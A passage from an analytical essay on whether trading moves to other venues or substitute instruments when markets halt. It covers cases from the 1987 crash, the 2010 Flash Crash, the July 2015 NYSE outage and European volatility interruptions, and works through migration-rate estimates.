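The reversal when futures trading resumed makes this more convincing than a rally alone would have. But it is one episode, on a day when rumours were circulating about bank credit and whether clearing houses (the bodies that guarantee trades) would survive. Companies were also announcing plans to buy back their own shares, although the task force credited the market's turn to a wave of announcements that came later, at around 2:00. The episode does show that a close substitute doesn't help a seller who lacks permission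 to trade it.

### Loosening the link with Rule 80A

The NYSE later adopted Rule 80A, a milder restriction on index arbitrage. After a large move in the market, it stopped arbitrageurs from pushing prices further in the same direction. They could not sell a share on a falling price or buy it on a rising one, but they could still trade if they waited for the price to move the other way.

Goldstein (2015), in *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets*, found that the rule reduced how much share prices moved within the day. The reduction was small but statistically significant. It was larger in rising markets than in falling ones, although the rule's supporters were worried about crashes. Goldstein was a visiting economist at the NYSE for much of the study and used its data, but a result this modest does little to promote the rule.

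The argument for a rule like Rule 80A is that it slows the spread of selling from futures to shares. The objection is that arbitrageurs who sell shares also buy futures, so selling kept out of New York stays in Chicago, with fewer buyers to meet it. Goldstein measured the benefit to shares. The events of October 20, 1987 suggest how such a rule could harm futures trading, although the ban that day was far stricter than Rule 80A and came during a panic.

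### The five-second pause of May 6, 2010

During the Flash Crash, trading in E-mini futures stopped for five seconds from 2:45:28 p.m., while shares kept trading. A market-wide circuit breaker for shares existed, but the fall did not trigger it.

CME's systems automatically stopped trading in the E-mini. When a feature called stop logic detects that stop-loss orders are about to set one another off and carry the price outside a permitted range, it puts the contract into a reserve state, in which traders can enter, change and cancel orders but cannot trade. The E-mini had lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the halt. It began to rise almost immediately afterwards and was back at its earlier level by 2:55.

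The final report by the CFTC and SEC staffs, in a passage reproduced by Mother Jones (2010), attributes the turn in prices to the five-second pause. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices steadied when trading resumed. The E-mini recovered first and SPY second, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. SPY is an exchange-traded fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500, which makes it the closest equivalent to the E-mini on the share market. The order of recovery is consistent with shares following futures.

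Five seconds is a long time for a trading computer. Goldstein cites research showing that, in April 2010, a futures trade in Chicago affected share prices in New York within about eight thousandths of a second. Sellers' software could easily have turned to SPY in that time. Orders to buy SPY had fallen to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of the morning's level, but SPY did not collapse.

This is weaker evidence against migration than it seems. In the 13 minutes before the pause, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. That averages about 190 contracts every five seconds, worth roughly $10 million, while the waiting orders for SPY were worth about $60 million. Even if all that excess selling had moved to SPY, those orders could probably have absorbed it, unless selling at the end was several times the average pace.

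Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, doubted that the pause explains the recovery. They found that reports of SPY trades began reaching the shared data feed late at about the time the crash started, and that the delay then grew, so traders' computers received old prices that looked new. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports started to carry a "late" label, and the recovery began just afterwards. On this account, firms stopped quoting because they could not trust their data and returned when they could tell which prices were old.

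The relabelling came shortly after the pause, so timing alone can't separate their effects. Aldrich and his colleagues called their idea preliminary and acknowledged that the pause may have been necessary for the data problem to clear. The late reports may also have been a symptom of frantic trading. But the official account has a gap too, because the large seller's program had sold about 35,000 of its intended 75,000 contracts before the pause and kept selling until 2:51 as prices rose. Whatever changed at 2:45 must therefore have brought buyers back.

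Lee and colleagues had a different complaint, that without futures trading the link between futures and shares would have broken for those five seconds. The link was probably already weak. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, cited by Aldrich and colleagues, found large unused arbitrage opportunities both before and after the pause.

### August 24, 2015

On Monday, August 24, 2015, futures and shares stopped one after the other. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a staff research note, SPY had fallen more than 5% below Friday's close before regular trading began at 9:30 a.m. The E-mini could not fall as far, because CME did not allow it to trade more than 5% below its previous close outside regular hours, and it had already reached that limit. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints part of the note, adds that the E-mini then stopped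 trading from 9:25 to 9:30.

Dealers therefore lacked the main price for the market as a whole in the last five minutes before the opening, when they most needed it. Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018), in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, report that some market commentators blamed the futures halt for uncertainty about where shares would open and for some of the disorder that followed. This explanation is plausible, but it is an opinion and not based on measurement.

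After 9:30 the futures could be traded again, but many shares could not. BlackRock (2015), a fund manager with a large exchange-traded fund business, found that almost half of NYSE-listed shares had not opened by 9:40. Many of those that did open started about 20% down. Rules introduced after the Flash Crash halted trading in a share or fund on every venue whenever its price moved too far too quickly. There were 1,278 such halts during the day. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* (Cui and Gozluklu, 2016) cites a press report that 471 shares and funds were affected, so many of them halted more than once.

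BlackRock's breakdown shows that 773 halts followed price rises and 505 followed falls, even though the day is known for a crash. The most likely reason is that prices had opened far too low and were recovering. If so, most of the halts delayed the correction of bad prices.

Trading in about a fifth of exchange-traded products (mostly funds) halted at some point. When many of the shares in a fund weren't trading, its market makers could not tell what the fund was worth or trade those shares to hedge. The arbitrage that normally keeps a fund's price near the value of its holdings broke down, and funds kept trading at prices nobody could check. Counts of halts don't show whether investors who could not sell their funds sold futures instead.

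### Overnight limits in March 2020

The same 5% limit on overnight futures took effect several times in March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic. The E-mini stayed open, but nobody could trade it below the limit. SPY kept trading and falling, and few people would buy the E-mini at the limit when SPY was cheaper.

The most detailed account is Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*. Optiver, a trading firm that makes markets in products like these, was arguing for replacing the limit with a short halt and an auction. Its figures cover three of the episodes, in which SPY's share of combined trading in the fund and the future rose from an average of 4% to 20%. Combined trading shrank to about $2 billion an hour, however, so less trading moved to SPY than the rise in share suggests.

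How far it shrank is unclear, because Optiver's numbers conflict. It gives an ordinary average of about $45 billion an hour, says that volume fell "by half", and later says that it fell by nearly 90%. The conflict matters less than it might, because all three versions give a migration rate close to zero:

| Ordinary combined volume per hour | SPY, ordinary | SPY at the limit | Futures trading lost | Migration rate |
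|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 billion (stated average) | $1.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $41.6 billion | −0.03 |
| $20 billion (a 90% fall) | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $17.6 billion | −0.02 |
| $4 billion (a fall by half) | $0.16 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.2 billion | 0.11 |

The calculation assumes that SPY's usual 4% share holds at night, which may be wrong. Even if SPY usually had no overnight trading, the last row would give a rate of only 0.17. Demand for futures was probably greater on those nights than usual, which would make the amount lost larger and the rate lower.

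Optiver attributes the lost trading to the many investors who use the future but cannot trade SPY, and so had to wait. The portfolio insurers of 1987 were in a similar position. Optiver is a trading firm that wants futures to stay open, so it has a reason to stress how much trading disappeared, but its explanation is believable.

Price discovery, however, did move to the fund. SPY and the future differed by more than 2% at times. In all three cases, the future dropped to the level SPY had implied when regular trading began and the limit lifted. SPY had reached that level with a small fraction of the usual trading, while the far larger futures market was held at its limit.

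### The CME outage of November 2025

A broken cooling system, rather than alarming news, caused the most recent halt. At 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on November 27, 2025, CME told clients that its futures and options markets had halted. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) traced the cause to a data centre in Aurora, Illinois. The halt lasted more than ten hours, according to The Wealth Advisor's *CME Outage*, and affected contracts on American and Japanese shares, government bonds, oil and gold.

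The halt came on the night of Thanksgiving, which makes it hard to measure how much trading moved elsewhere. Capital Brief reported that CME planned to have share futures fully open by 8:30 the next morning, an hour before regular share trading in New York. The NYSE and Nasdaq seemed unaffected, but the halt had hardly tested them. Traders in Asia and Europe bore more of the disruption.

Many brokers offer customers contracts that they price from CME's futures. When those prices froze, many withdrew the contracts, according to Live Bitcoin News (2025), a minor outlet relaying a Reuters report. CMC Markets, an online broker, removed several commodity contracts, and its staff tried to work out other prices from the firm's own data, knowing that this was riskier. Brokers had working systems and willing customers, so they could in principle have taken CME's business for the night, but they lacked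 a price to copy.

### When one share halts and related shares trade on

Three studies have looked at what happens to related shares when one share halts, and they disagree.

Cui and Gozluklu studied 54 halts in large American companies between June 2010 and March 2013. At the time, a 10% move within five minutes stopped trading in a share for five minutes. They excluded halts that company announcements clearly explained. For each halted share, they picked the five others whose returns over the previous six months had moved most closely with it, after removing the effects of the whole market, company size and the difference between cheap and expensive shares. They also picked partners that might suit pairs traders, who bet that two shares with similar price histories will come back together after drifting apart. During the halts, trading volume and short-term volatility rose in these related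 shares.

Brugler and colleagues found a different result in London. They studied more than 169 halts among 600 shares in July and August 2011. A London halt began when a price moved too far from the last trade or the last auction, and lasted about five minutes. They compared the rest of the market during each halt with times when a share had come within 1% of the threshold without crossing it, at a similar date and time of day. During the halts, volatility in other shares was lower by about half a standard deviation, and spreads were slightly narrower. The difference in volume was not statistically significant.

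Including near-misses, similar price jumps that led to no halt, strengthens the London study. A 10% jump in one company's shares may lead people to trade its competitors whether or not the exchange halts the shares. The American results include no such comparison, so they may partly reflect the jump rather than the halt.

However, Cui and Gozluklu examined the few shares that traders were most likely to use as substitutes, while Brugler and colleagues averaged across all the other shares on the exchange. If orders blocked in one share had moved into five others, the effect could easily disappear in an average of nearly 600. The London finding is good evidence that halts did not unsettle the market in general during those two months, but it provides little evidence about close substitutes.

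The third study, by Christine Jiang, Thomas McInish and James Upson, examined news halts on the NYSE. As Brugler and colleagues summarise it, related shares had more trades, higher volume and more shares on offer at the quoted prices during these halts, but wider spreads. Some of that trading may have come from people who wanted the halted share. Others may have been guessing what the news would mean for its competitors, and would have traded even if the share had stayed open.

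## When the New York Stock Exchange was closed and its rivals were open

On July 8, 2015, a software fault closed the NYSE from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m., more than half the trading day. Nasdaq, BATS and other venues kept trading NYSE-listed shares, so investors did not need substitutes such as index futures or shares in competing companies. Most of the trading seems to have moved to those venues, at a modest extra cost for shares in large companies and a bigger one for shares in small companies. Trading elsewhere has been far more expensive when the NYSE delayed opening a stock because buy and sell orders were badly out of balance.

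### An exchange that emptied before it closed

The NYSE had installed new software on one of its trading units, which handle orders in particular shares. The gateways that connect customers to those units did not have the matching version (Lorenzetti, 2015, *NYSE explains why it went down Wednesday*). Staff updated the gateways before the market opened, but the update made the problems spread.

At 10:37 a.m. the exchange told customers that everything was working normally. Eight minutes later its internal monitors began issuing alerts. The SEC's enforcement order, *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2018), describes what followed. From 10:51, other venues and brokers declared self-help against the NYSE or stopped sending it orders. By 11:14, 22 of its 25 main trading units had lost contact with some of the gateways. The exchange's president ordered a full suspension at about 11:27,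 and it took effect five minutes later.

By then most of the trading had gone. The NYSE usually handled about 10% of all US share trading. Figures from the market data firm Nanex, which Gandel (2015), in *This is why the NYSE shut down today*, reported the same day, show its share dropping well before the suspension:

| Time | NYSE share of all US share trading |
|---|---|
| 9:45 a.m. | 8% |
| 10:45 | 7.4% |
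| 11:00 | 4.8% |
| 11:20 | 2.6% |
| 11:32 | 2% |

Throughout this period the NYSE kept marking its quotes as automated, although many customers could not reach them. Other venues were therefore supposed to respect those prices unless they invoked self-help. The SEC later found that the exchange had negligently misled the market about its quotes, and the NYSE settled without admitting or denying the finding.

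After suspending trading, the exchange cancelled every open order, so nobody could leave an order waiting on its book. *NYSE Outage Draws Scrutiny* (Flanagan, 2015) reports that the NYSE chose not to use its backup site in Chicago because traders would have had to re-route their orders there. Traders already had working connections to the NYSE's competitors.

Customers could trade elsewhere only because the suspension did not apply to other venues. By contrast, when a software fault led NYSE Arca to suspend trading in 134 securities on March 31, 2015, its staff followed the wrong procedure and sent out a message that halted those securities on every exchange. Arca lifted that halt after about 20 minutes, which allowed other exchanges to trade the securities, but it did not resume its own trading for roughly two hours.

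### Where the trading went

The S&P 500 closed 1.7% down on July 8, close to its level just before the NYSE stopped trading. A researcher who looked only at NYSE-listed shares could easily confuse the effects of the outage with those of a nervous market. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) therefore used Nasdaq-listed shares as a comparison group, because they were exposed to the same general news but did not trade on the NYSE. The analysis covered shares in US companies, left out funds, and divided the day into the periods before, during and after the suspension. It compared volumes in each period with those on other days between January and July.

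Trading in NYSE-listed shares totaled $87.3 billion that day, within the daily range of $65 billion to $126 billion for the year so far. The way trading was split among the three periods was not clearly unusual either, so traders do not seem to have simply postponed their trades until the NYSE reopened. Nasdaq took much of the trading the NYSE had lost, and Arca, BATS and several other exchanges also gained, while the off-exchange share hardly changed.

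Greenwich Associates' *Beyond Rubbernecking* (2015), a consultancy's note published six days later, shows a similar pattern. Compared with the average of the days before and after, BATS gained 18% and Nasdaq 14%, while off-exchange volume was flat. These figures cover the whole day, so the gains during the outage were probably larger. The consultancy thought brokers had set up their routers to replace one exchange with another. Arca gained the least of the large exchanges, perhaps because some brokers avoided a venue with the same owner as the one that had just failed.

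The NYSE's share of trading was still low in the last 50 minutes of the day, after the exchange had reopened, apparently because traders were cautious. By the next day, its share was slightly above its level before the outage, so the outage had not driven customers away.

### How much moved

These results suggest a migration rate near 1, but not an exact figure, because nobody knows how much would have traded with the NYSE open. Let s be the fraction of trading in its own listings that the NYSE would have handled, and g the fraction by which total trading in them fell short of what it would have been. The other venues gained s − g of the total and the NYSE lost s, so the migration rate is

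m = 1 − g / s

Suppose the NYSE would have handled a quarter of the trading, about its share in October 2009. Small errors in the estimate of total trading then make a large difference:

| Total trading during the outage, compared with an outage-free day | Migration rate |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.0 |
| 5% lower | 0.8 |
| 10% lower | 0.6 |
| 20% lower | 0.2 |
| 25% lower | 0 |

An ordinary daily total is weak evidence that the NYSE's trading moved to other venues. If the hours of the outage normally carry half the day's trading, and none of the NYSE's usual quarter share had moved, the market would have lost about an eighth of the day's volume. The total without the outage would then have been about $100 billion, which is also well within the year's range. The SEC acknowledged that volume might have been higher if the NYSE had stayed open.

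The steady off-exchange share is better evidence. Suppose off-exchange venues normally handle 35 of every 100 shares traded and the NYSE handles 25. If the NYSE's 25 had disappeared, the off-exchange share would have risen to 35 out of 75, or 47%, with no extra trades. The share barely changed, so either off-exchange trading fell sharply or other exchanges replaced most of the NYSE's lost volume. Greenwich Associates reported flat off-exchange volume, which makes a sharp fall unlikely.

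Nasdaq-listed shares allow another rough check. On July 8, NYSE-listed volume was 1.59 times Nasdaq-listed volume, which was $55 billion. The ratio between the two groups' highest daily volumes that year was about 1.67, as was the ratio between their lowest, although the extreme days may not have been the same for both groups. If 1.67 was normal, NYSE-listed trading was almost $5 billion below the expected level. If all of that shortfall occurred during the outage, and those hours normally account for half of a day's trading, then total trading during the outage was about 10% low and the migration rate was 0.6. But the ratio varied from day to day, and the SEC found nothing unusual about its value on July 8, so the shortfall may be due to chance. The migration rate was probably well over half and could have been close to 1.

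### What it cost to trade elsewhere

During the outage, the NYSE announced that its listed shares "continue to trade unaffected on other market centers" (The Next Web, *NYSE trading halted due to technical issue*, 2015). The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, also said they were trading normally (Powell, *NYSE Suspends All Trading for Three Hours Due to ‘Technical Issue’*, 2015). Trading volume was roughly normal, but spreads were not.

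SEC staff measured each share's spread as a percentage of its price, once a minute, using the best bid and offer on any exchange. Between 11:24 and 11:43 the average for NYSE-listed shares rose from 18.3 to 26.9 basis points, or hundredths of a percent. On a $40 share, that takes the spread from about 7 cents to 11. The last column below gives the extra cost of buying $10,000 of shares at the offer, which is half the increase in the spread:

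| NYSE-listed companies | Spread at 11:24 | Spread at 11:43 | Increase | Increase for Nasdaq-listed companies | Extra cost on $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 30% | 41.9 | 63.2 | 51% | 2% | $10.65 |
| Middle 40% | 11.4 | 15.6 | 37% | 9% | $2.10 |
| Largest 30% | 4.5 | 6.0 | 33% | 8% | $0.74 |
| All | 18.3 | 26.9 | 47% | 2% | $4.30 |

The average of 47% counts every company equally, and small companies account for about three-quarters of the increase. Most trading by value is in large companies, where the extra cost was tiny. Even the 33% for large companies may be too high, because it depends on their spreads at a single moment, 11:24. Over the whole suspension, their spreads were about the same as in the 90 minutes before it. The figures for small companies may be too low, because the NYSE had been failing for more than half an hour by 11:24 and spreads may already have widened.

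Average depth, the value of shares offered and wanted at the best prices, fell 20%, from $87,659 to $69,712, compared with 3% for Nasdaq-listed shares. Almost all of the lasting decline was in the shares of large companies. Depth recovered by 12:30 for middle-sized companies and rose for most of the suspension for small ones.

The SEC based its explanation on how often the NYSE had been alone in offering the best price. In the first seven months of 2015, it was alone for 7% to 11% of the day in the average NYSE-listed share. The figure was below 3% for the most-traded tenth of shares and between 10% and 25% for the least-traded three-tenths.

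Two hypothetical stocks show the difference. The NYSE and Nasdaq each have buyers for 500 shares of a large company at $40.00. If the NYSE closes, the best bid and the spread stay the same, but depth halves to 500 shares. For a small company, the NYSE has a buyer for 300 shares at $12.00, and the best bid elsewhere is for 300 shares at $11.95. If the NYSE closes, depth at the best price is still 300 shares, but the spread widens by five cents and sellers get that much less per share. Steady depth in small companies' shares therefore doesn't mean that the closure did no harm.

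The loss of the NYSE's quotes probably can't explain all of the 51% increase in small companies' spreads. Even if the NYSE alone had offered the best price on each side a quarter of the time, the next-best price elsewhere would have had to be a full normal spread away on average. That is a large gap, though possible in shares that rarely trade. Dealers on other venues may also have quoted more cautiously, especially before they knew what had gone wrong. A trader at the brokerage Wedbush told Flanagan that his firm had first feared a cyber attack and worried much less once it learned that a systems upgrade was to blame. Spreads in small companies then narrowed over the afternoon. The SEC suggested that the wider spreads had attracted more orders to the other exchanges, and that the resulting competition brought spreads back down.

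The closing auction would have been harder to move than ordinary trading. It produces the official closing price, which many mutual funds use to value their holdings, and it works only if large numbers of buyers and sellers send their orders to the same place. A router can find another buyer for 500 shares, but it can't set up an auction. The NYSE reopened in time to hold its closing auction that day. In May 2016 another fault halted NYSE trading in 199 stocks for about three hours while they traded elsewhere, but the exchange again recovered before the close. Markets Media's *NYSE-Nasdaq 'Backup' Plan Parsed* (2016) describes a proposal, then awaiting SEC approval, for another exchange to run the closing auction if the home exchange could not repair its systems by 3 p.m. The plan, which named Arca as the first choice, would let traders know in advance where to send their orders.

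### When the halt is about the price

The July 2015 fault gave no information about any company's value. By contrast, when the NYSE delays an opening because of an order imbalance, as it did for many shares on October 19, 1987, it is still looking for a price at which buyers and sellers can meet, and other venues can start trading before it finds one.

*When a halt is not a halt* (Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides, 2011) examines trades made away from the NYSE during a sample of these delayed openings. It also examines the limit orders waiting on electronic communication networks (ECNs), which are computer systems that match orders outside the exchanges. The paper considers what this trading cost and whether it helped establish a price.

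Trading costs and volatility on the other venues were both extremely high during the delays. One likely reason is that buying is riskier for a dealer during an order imbalance than it was during the NYSE outage of July 8, 2015. That day, a dealer on Nasdaq could assume that most new sellers had come because the NYSE was broken. During an imbalance, the dealer knows that many people want to sell but not how far the price must fall to fill their orders, and anyone in a hurry may know more about the news than the dealer does. The dealer therefore needs a wide spread to make buying worthwhile.

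The delays may not have caused all of the cost. Shares with large imbalances usually have important news, and they would probably have been expensive to trade even if the NYSE had opened on time. Paying the high cost wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. Someone who sold at a poor price on an ECN may still have done better than those who waited, if the NYSE then opened even lower.

Trades on other venues also provided a good deal of information about the share's value, which improved market conditions after the delay. The waiting limit orders carried information even before the halt began. During the halt, the imbalance between buy and sell orders on the ECNs shrank, and new orders gathered around the eventual NYSE opening price. For example, a hypothetical share that closed at $50 might trade at $46, $43 and $45 on other venues, with more and more orders collecting near $45. The NYSE would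 then have a much better idea of where to open.

Impatient traders pay the high costs of trading on the other venues, but the information from their trades mostly helps those who wait for the NYSE, who get a more reliable opening price. Closing the other venues during the delay would save impatient traders money but deprive everyone else of this guide to the price. Traders had less need for such a guide in July 2015, because continuous trading elsewhere had kept the price up to date.

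### Orders that wait

Many traders wait when the NYSE halts trading in a share. Corwin and Lipson (2000), in *Order Flow and Liquidity around NYSE Trading Halts*, found that traders submitted and cancelled significantly more orders on the exchange during halts than at other times. Orders that arrived during the halt made up a large part of the book when trading resumed. The reopening price predicted later prices well, which suggests that the waiting orders contained useful information of their own.

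Some of these traders could not have traded elsewhere, because a halt for company news applies to every venue. In an imbalance halt they could in principle have done so, but when Corwin and Lipson wrote, the NYSE still handled most trading in its own listings and other venues were thinly traded. Their results are therefore better evidence of how an exchange can gather orders during a halt than of how today's traders would choose between waiting and leaving.

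Waiting makes sense if the exchange will reopen with a good auction, in which large buy and sell orders can offset each other. Barclay, Hendershott and Jones studied days when index futures expire and arbitrageurs have to unwind large share positions at the opening. They found that gathering orders in a single opening auction gave better prices when many people needed to trade at once.

The exchange also has to allow enough time for quoting before trading resumes. Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002), in *Nasdaq Trading Halts*, compared two ways of reopening after company news. When Nasdaq reopened a share on the same day, after only five minutes of quoting by dealers, spreads more than doubled and volatility rose to over nine times its normal level. When it reopened the next day after 90 minutes of quoting, spreads were not significantly different from normal and volatility rose much less.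 Traders also had the night to digest the news in the second case, so the longer quoting period may not explain the whole difference.

In July 2015 customers had little reason to wait for the NYSE to reopen. It had cancelled their orders and could not tell them when trading would resume, and other exchanges offered almost the same prices for shares in large companies. Customers have a much better reason to wait when an exchange keeps their orders and holds an auction within minutes, which may partly explain why trading elsewhere fell during some European halts.

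## European halts during which trading elsewhere fell

Two large European studies found that when a primary market halted trading in a share for a few minutes, trading also nearly stopped on the venues that stayed open. Economists had long expected traders to move to these smaller venues instead. The most likely reason they didn't is that the smaller venues depend on the primary market's price, but American cases show that this can't be the whole explanation.

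### What the theory predicted

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, modelled traders who worry that a halt may come before they finish trading. In the single-market version, they trade earlier than they would otherwise choose. This can increase the price swings that circuit breakers are meant to reduce.

An invented example, much simpler than his model, shows the logic. A fund has to sell 1,000 shares today. Large sales push the price down, so selling q hundred shares at once costs the fund q² dollars. With no risk of a halt, it should sell 500 in the morning and 500 in the afternoon, at a cost of 25 + 25 = $50. Now suppose a halt has a one-in-four chance of preventing afternoon trading, and each hundred shares left unsold costs the fund $24. The cheapest plan is then to sell 600 in the morning and 400 in the afternoon, for an expected cost of $72, compared with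 $73.75 for equal halves. If every seller does the same, morning selling rises by a fifth and the price drops closer to the level that triggers the halt, which economists call the magnet effect.

Subrahmanyam then added a second market. The "dominant" market is more liquid than the "satellite" market, and the circuit breaker stops both. Traders switch from the dominant market to the satellite. Price swings and liquidity fall on the dominant market and rise on the satellite.

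Traders may switch to a satellite market even though the same breaker will also stop trading there. The likely reason is that the trigger depends on the dominant market's price, so a sale on the satellite does less to set it off. Subrahmanyam wrote in *Stock market circuit breakers*, a 2012 review for the British government, that investors will move their trades to substitute markets if price moves in one market trigger the breaker.

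These traders move before the halt, while both markets are open, and have no other market to move to once it begins. Later papers often cite the model for a different claim, that traders leave for other venues during a halt that applies to only one market. Subrahmanyam did make that claim, but in the 2012 review. He wrote that if a circuit breaker halted trading in a multinational company's shares in the Netherlands, volume was "sure to migrate" outside the EU or to dark pools, private venues where institutions trade without displaying their orders. He offered no data, and noted that no experiment had yet tested whether an approaching halt drives trading to another market.

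Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999), in *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, ran nine experimental markets in which trading could close, halt temporarily or continue without interruption. Traders sped up as the price neared the level that would trigger a halt or close, according to Subrahmanyam's review, which cites the later published version. The rule in force made no difference to trading profits or to how far prices deviated from fundamental value.

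Evidence from real markets is mixed on the magnet effect, in which prices accelerate towards a limit as they approach it. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) cites research on Taiwan that found this effect near the upper limit but only weak signs of it near the lower one. It also cites an American study by Brogaard and Roshak, which compared shares that had circuit breakers with shares that did not have them yet and found no magnet effect. Informed traders seemed to hold back as the limit approached, because a halt would have left them unable to use what they knew.

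### More than two thousand halts in Germany

Clapham, Gomber and Panz, in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* (2017), tested the claim about trading during a halt using shares of the 30 large companies in Germany's DAX index. The primary market for these shares is Xetra, the electronic trading system of the exchange operator Deutsche Börse. During a volatility interruption, Xetra replaces continuous trading with an auction for two minutes plus a random period of up to 30 seconds. The three main rival venues, Chi-X, Bats and Turquoise, rejected individual orders priced far from the market but never stopped trading. Together with Xetra, they handled about 99% of the trading in these shares on public order books.

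Xetra interrupted trading in this way 3,048 times between January 2011 and September 2015. Clapham and his co-authors dropped interruptions too close to a scheduled auction or another interruption, and five with faulty data, which left 2,337. They compared each one with the 15 minutes before and the 15 minutes after.

| Average | 15 minutes before | During the interruption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
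| Xetra: volume per minute | €630,000 | €220,000 | −64% |
| Open venues: volume per minute | €320,000 | €40,000 | −86% |
| Open venues: trades per minute | 50.7 | 7.9 | −84% |
| Open venues: spread, basis points | 10.0 | 41.0 | +309% |
| Open venues: depth near the current price | €290,000 | €50,000 | −82% |
| Open venues: volatility, basis points | 9.1 | 5.8 | −36% |

The open venues lost €280,000 of volume a minute, while Xetra would have traded about €630,000 a minute had it stayed open. That gives a migration rate of about −0.44. The baseline could be too high because trading surges just before an interruption, but changing it makes little difference. The rate is −0.45 if the last five minutes before the interruption are left out and −0.42 if the 15 minutes afterwards are used. The true rate could be zero only if trading on the open venues had repeatedly been about to collapse anyway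 just as Xetra stopped.

Xetra's share of trading rose from 66% to 79%, which is surprising for a venue that has just stopped continuous trading. The increase comes from the auction. For about two minutes Xetra executes nothing, and the open venues have 100% of what little trading there is. Then the orders that have collected on Xetra execute together at one price, and this single trade counts as part of the interruption. At the average volumes in the table, an interruption of two and a quarter minutes would end with an auction worth about €500,000. The three open venues would have traded about €90,000 between them in that time. (This implies a share of 85% for Xetra. The 79% is an average across interruptions, in which small ones count as much as large ones.)

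So most people who traded during an interruption did so in Xetra's auction. But the value traded in the auction was much lower than in the ordinary trading it replaced. Most of the volume missing from the open venues was delayed until continuous trading resumed, or never traded, rather than moving to Xetra.

Clapham and colleagues also found no sign that volatility had spilled over to the open venues. This result is weaker than the fall in volume, because with only eight trades a minute there are few prices to vary. However, at the average spreads, buying €10,000 of shares on an open venue during an interruption cost about €20 more than the midpoint between bid and offer, compared with about €4 more for anyone who waited for Xetra to resume.

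The same figures allow a rough check on whether traders left Xetra in anticipation of a halt, as the 1994 model predicts. In the last five minutes before an interruption, volume was about 57% higher on Xetra than in the previous ten minutes, and about 43% higher on the other venues. Trading increased, but it didn't move away from the primary market. This isn't a fair test of the model, because Xetra keeps its trigger thresholds secret, so traders could only guess that a halt was near. The other venues also had no breaker that traders needed to avoid triggering.

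### Who stopped trading

Clapham and colleagues next looked at which interruptions shifted trading towards Xetra the most. They measured how widely trading was spread across venues, using an index that equals 1 if one venue has all the trading and 2 if two venues split it equally. They then used a regression to try to explain how far the index fell during each interruption.

Trading on the venues that stayed open fell further for shares whose trading was normally spread more widely across venues. This follows almost arithmetically, although the paper calls it counter-intuitive. If trading on the open venues nearly stops in every halt, the shares that normally trade most there will show the largest falls. The result is therefore poor evidence that competition between venues strengthens the primary market.

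The shift was also larger when high-frequency traders seemed more active. These are firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, often buying on one venue to sell on another. During an interruption, a firm that buys on Chi-X can't immediately sell on Xetra and has no current Xetra price to compare with the Chi-X price, so it has good reason to stop quoting. High-frequency firms accounted for 30% to 49% of trades on European markets at the time but only 3% of trades in auctions, according to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

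This explanation fits what is known about market makers, but the statistical support for it is modest. The data did not identify high-frequency firms, so Clapham and colleagues used the number of orders per trade on Xetra as a stand-in. They describe the effect as significant in all four of their regressions, but in one it misses the usual threshold for significance. All the factors together explain less than a quarter of the differences between interruptions.

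### The "hidden" circuit breaker

Guillaumie and colleagues at ESMA studied a similar question across the EU. Their data covered 10,000 instruments from April to December 2016, with a share counted once for each venue where it traded. They found 8,896 circuit-breaker halts on 20 venues. Most venues halted a share for about four minutes on average, but the average was ten minutes at Borsa Italiana in Milan and twelve at Euronext Brussels.

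When a primary market halted a share, trading fell sharply on the satellite venues that stayed open. Typical spreads there rose from 40 basis points to 110, volatility fell by 70%, and cancellations outnumbered new orders. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" circuit breaker, because no rule has halted trading on the satellite and its systems are working normally.

Trading on the satellite probably falls because market makers there cancel or widen their quotes when they can no longer see the primary market's price. Traders who find only bad prices on the satellite then wait a few minutes for the auction, which gives the remaining market makers even less reason to stay. Quotes return quickly once the auction produces a price and continuous trading resumes, but spreads take longer to recover. In the first two minutes, satellite spreads were still 7.4 basis points wider than before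 the halt, and over ten minutes they were 3.1 basis points wider.

The trading that continued contributed very little to finding the new price. By contrast, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that during the NYSE's delayed openings, trades on other venues were a useful guide to where the share would open.

The ESMA study also covers the reverse case, in which a satellite halted a share and the primary market stayed open. New orders on the primary market rose by 28%, while spreads and cancellations there did not change. Guillaumie and colleagues attribute the extra orders to investors moving from the halted satellite. Some of the orders probably had another cause, since a price move large enough to halt trading on a satellite also attracts traders on other venues. Turnover on the primary market rose by much less than orders did. Still, the increase is the opposite of what happened when the primary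 market halted.

To get clean comparisons, both studies excluded halts that closely followed another halt in the same share, which leaves out the most turbulent moments. On June 24, 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the EU, 658 of the 1,250 halts in the ESMA data came within ten minutes of another halt. A trader who has waited through two auctions without getting a usable price might be more willing to try another venue.

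Neither study looked at dark pools separately or followed orders outside the EU, the two places where Subrahmanyam expected volume to go. Clapham and colleagues counted only public order books and acknowledge that a significant amount of trading takes place elsewhere. Large institutions could have traded privately with each other during these halts without those trades appearing in the German figures.

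Some traders may have switched to shares in similar companies. On November 22, 2016, a fake news report about the earnings of Vinci, a French construction company, sent its shares down 19% in seven minutes, and they recovered over the next six. Euronext's Paris exchange halted them three times between 15:10 and 15:23. Shares in Eiffage, another French construction company, fell about 3%, and trading in them increased while Vinci's shares were halted. Guillaumie and colleagues suspect speculators were betting on the price at which Vinci would reopen. This is one case, and some of those traders may have thought the news was bad for Eiffage too.

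### Why trading moves in some cases and not in others

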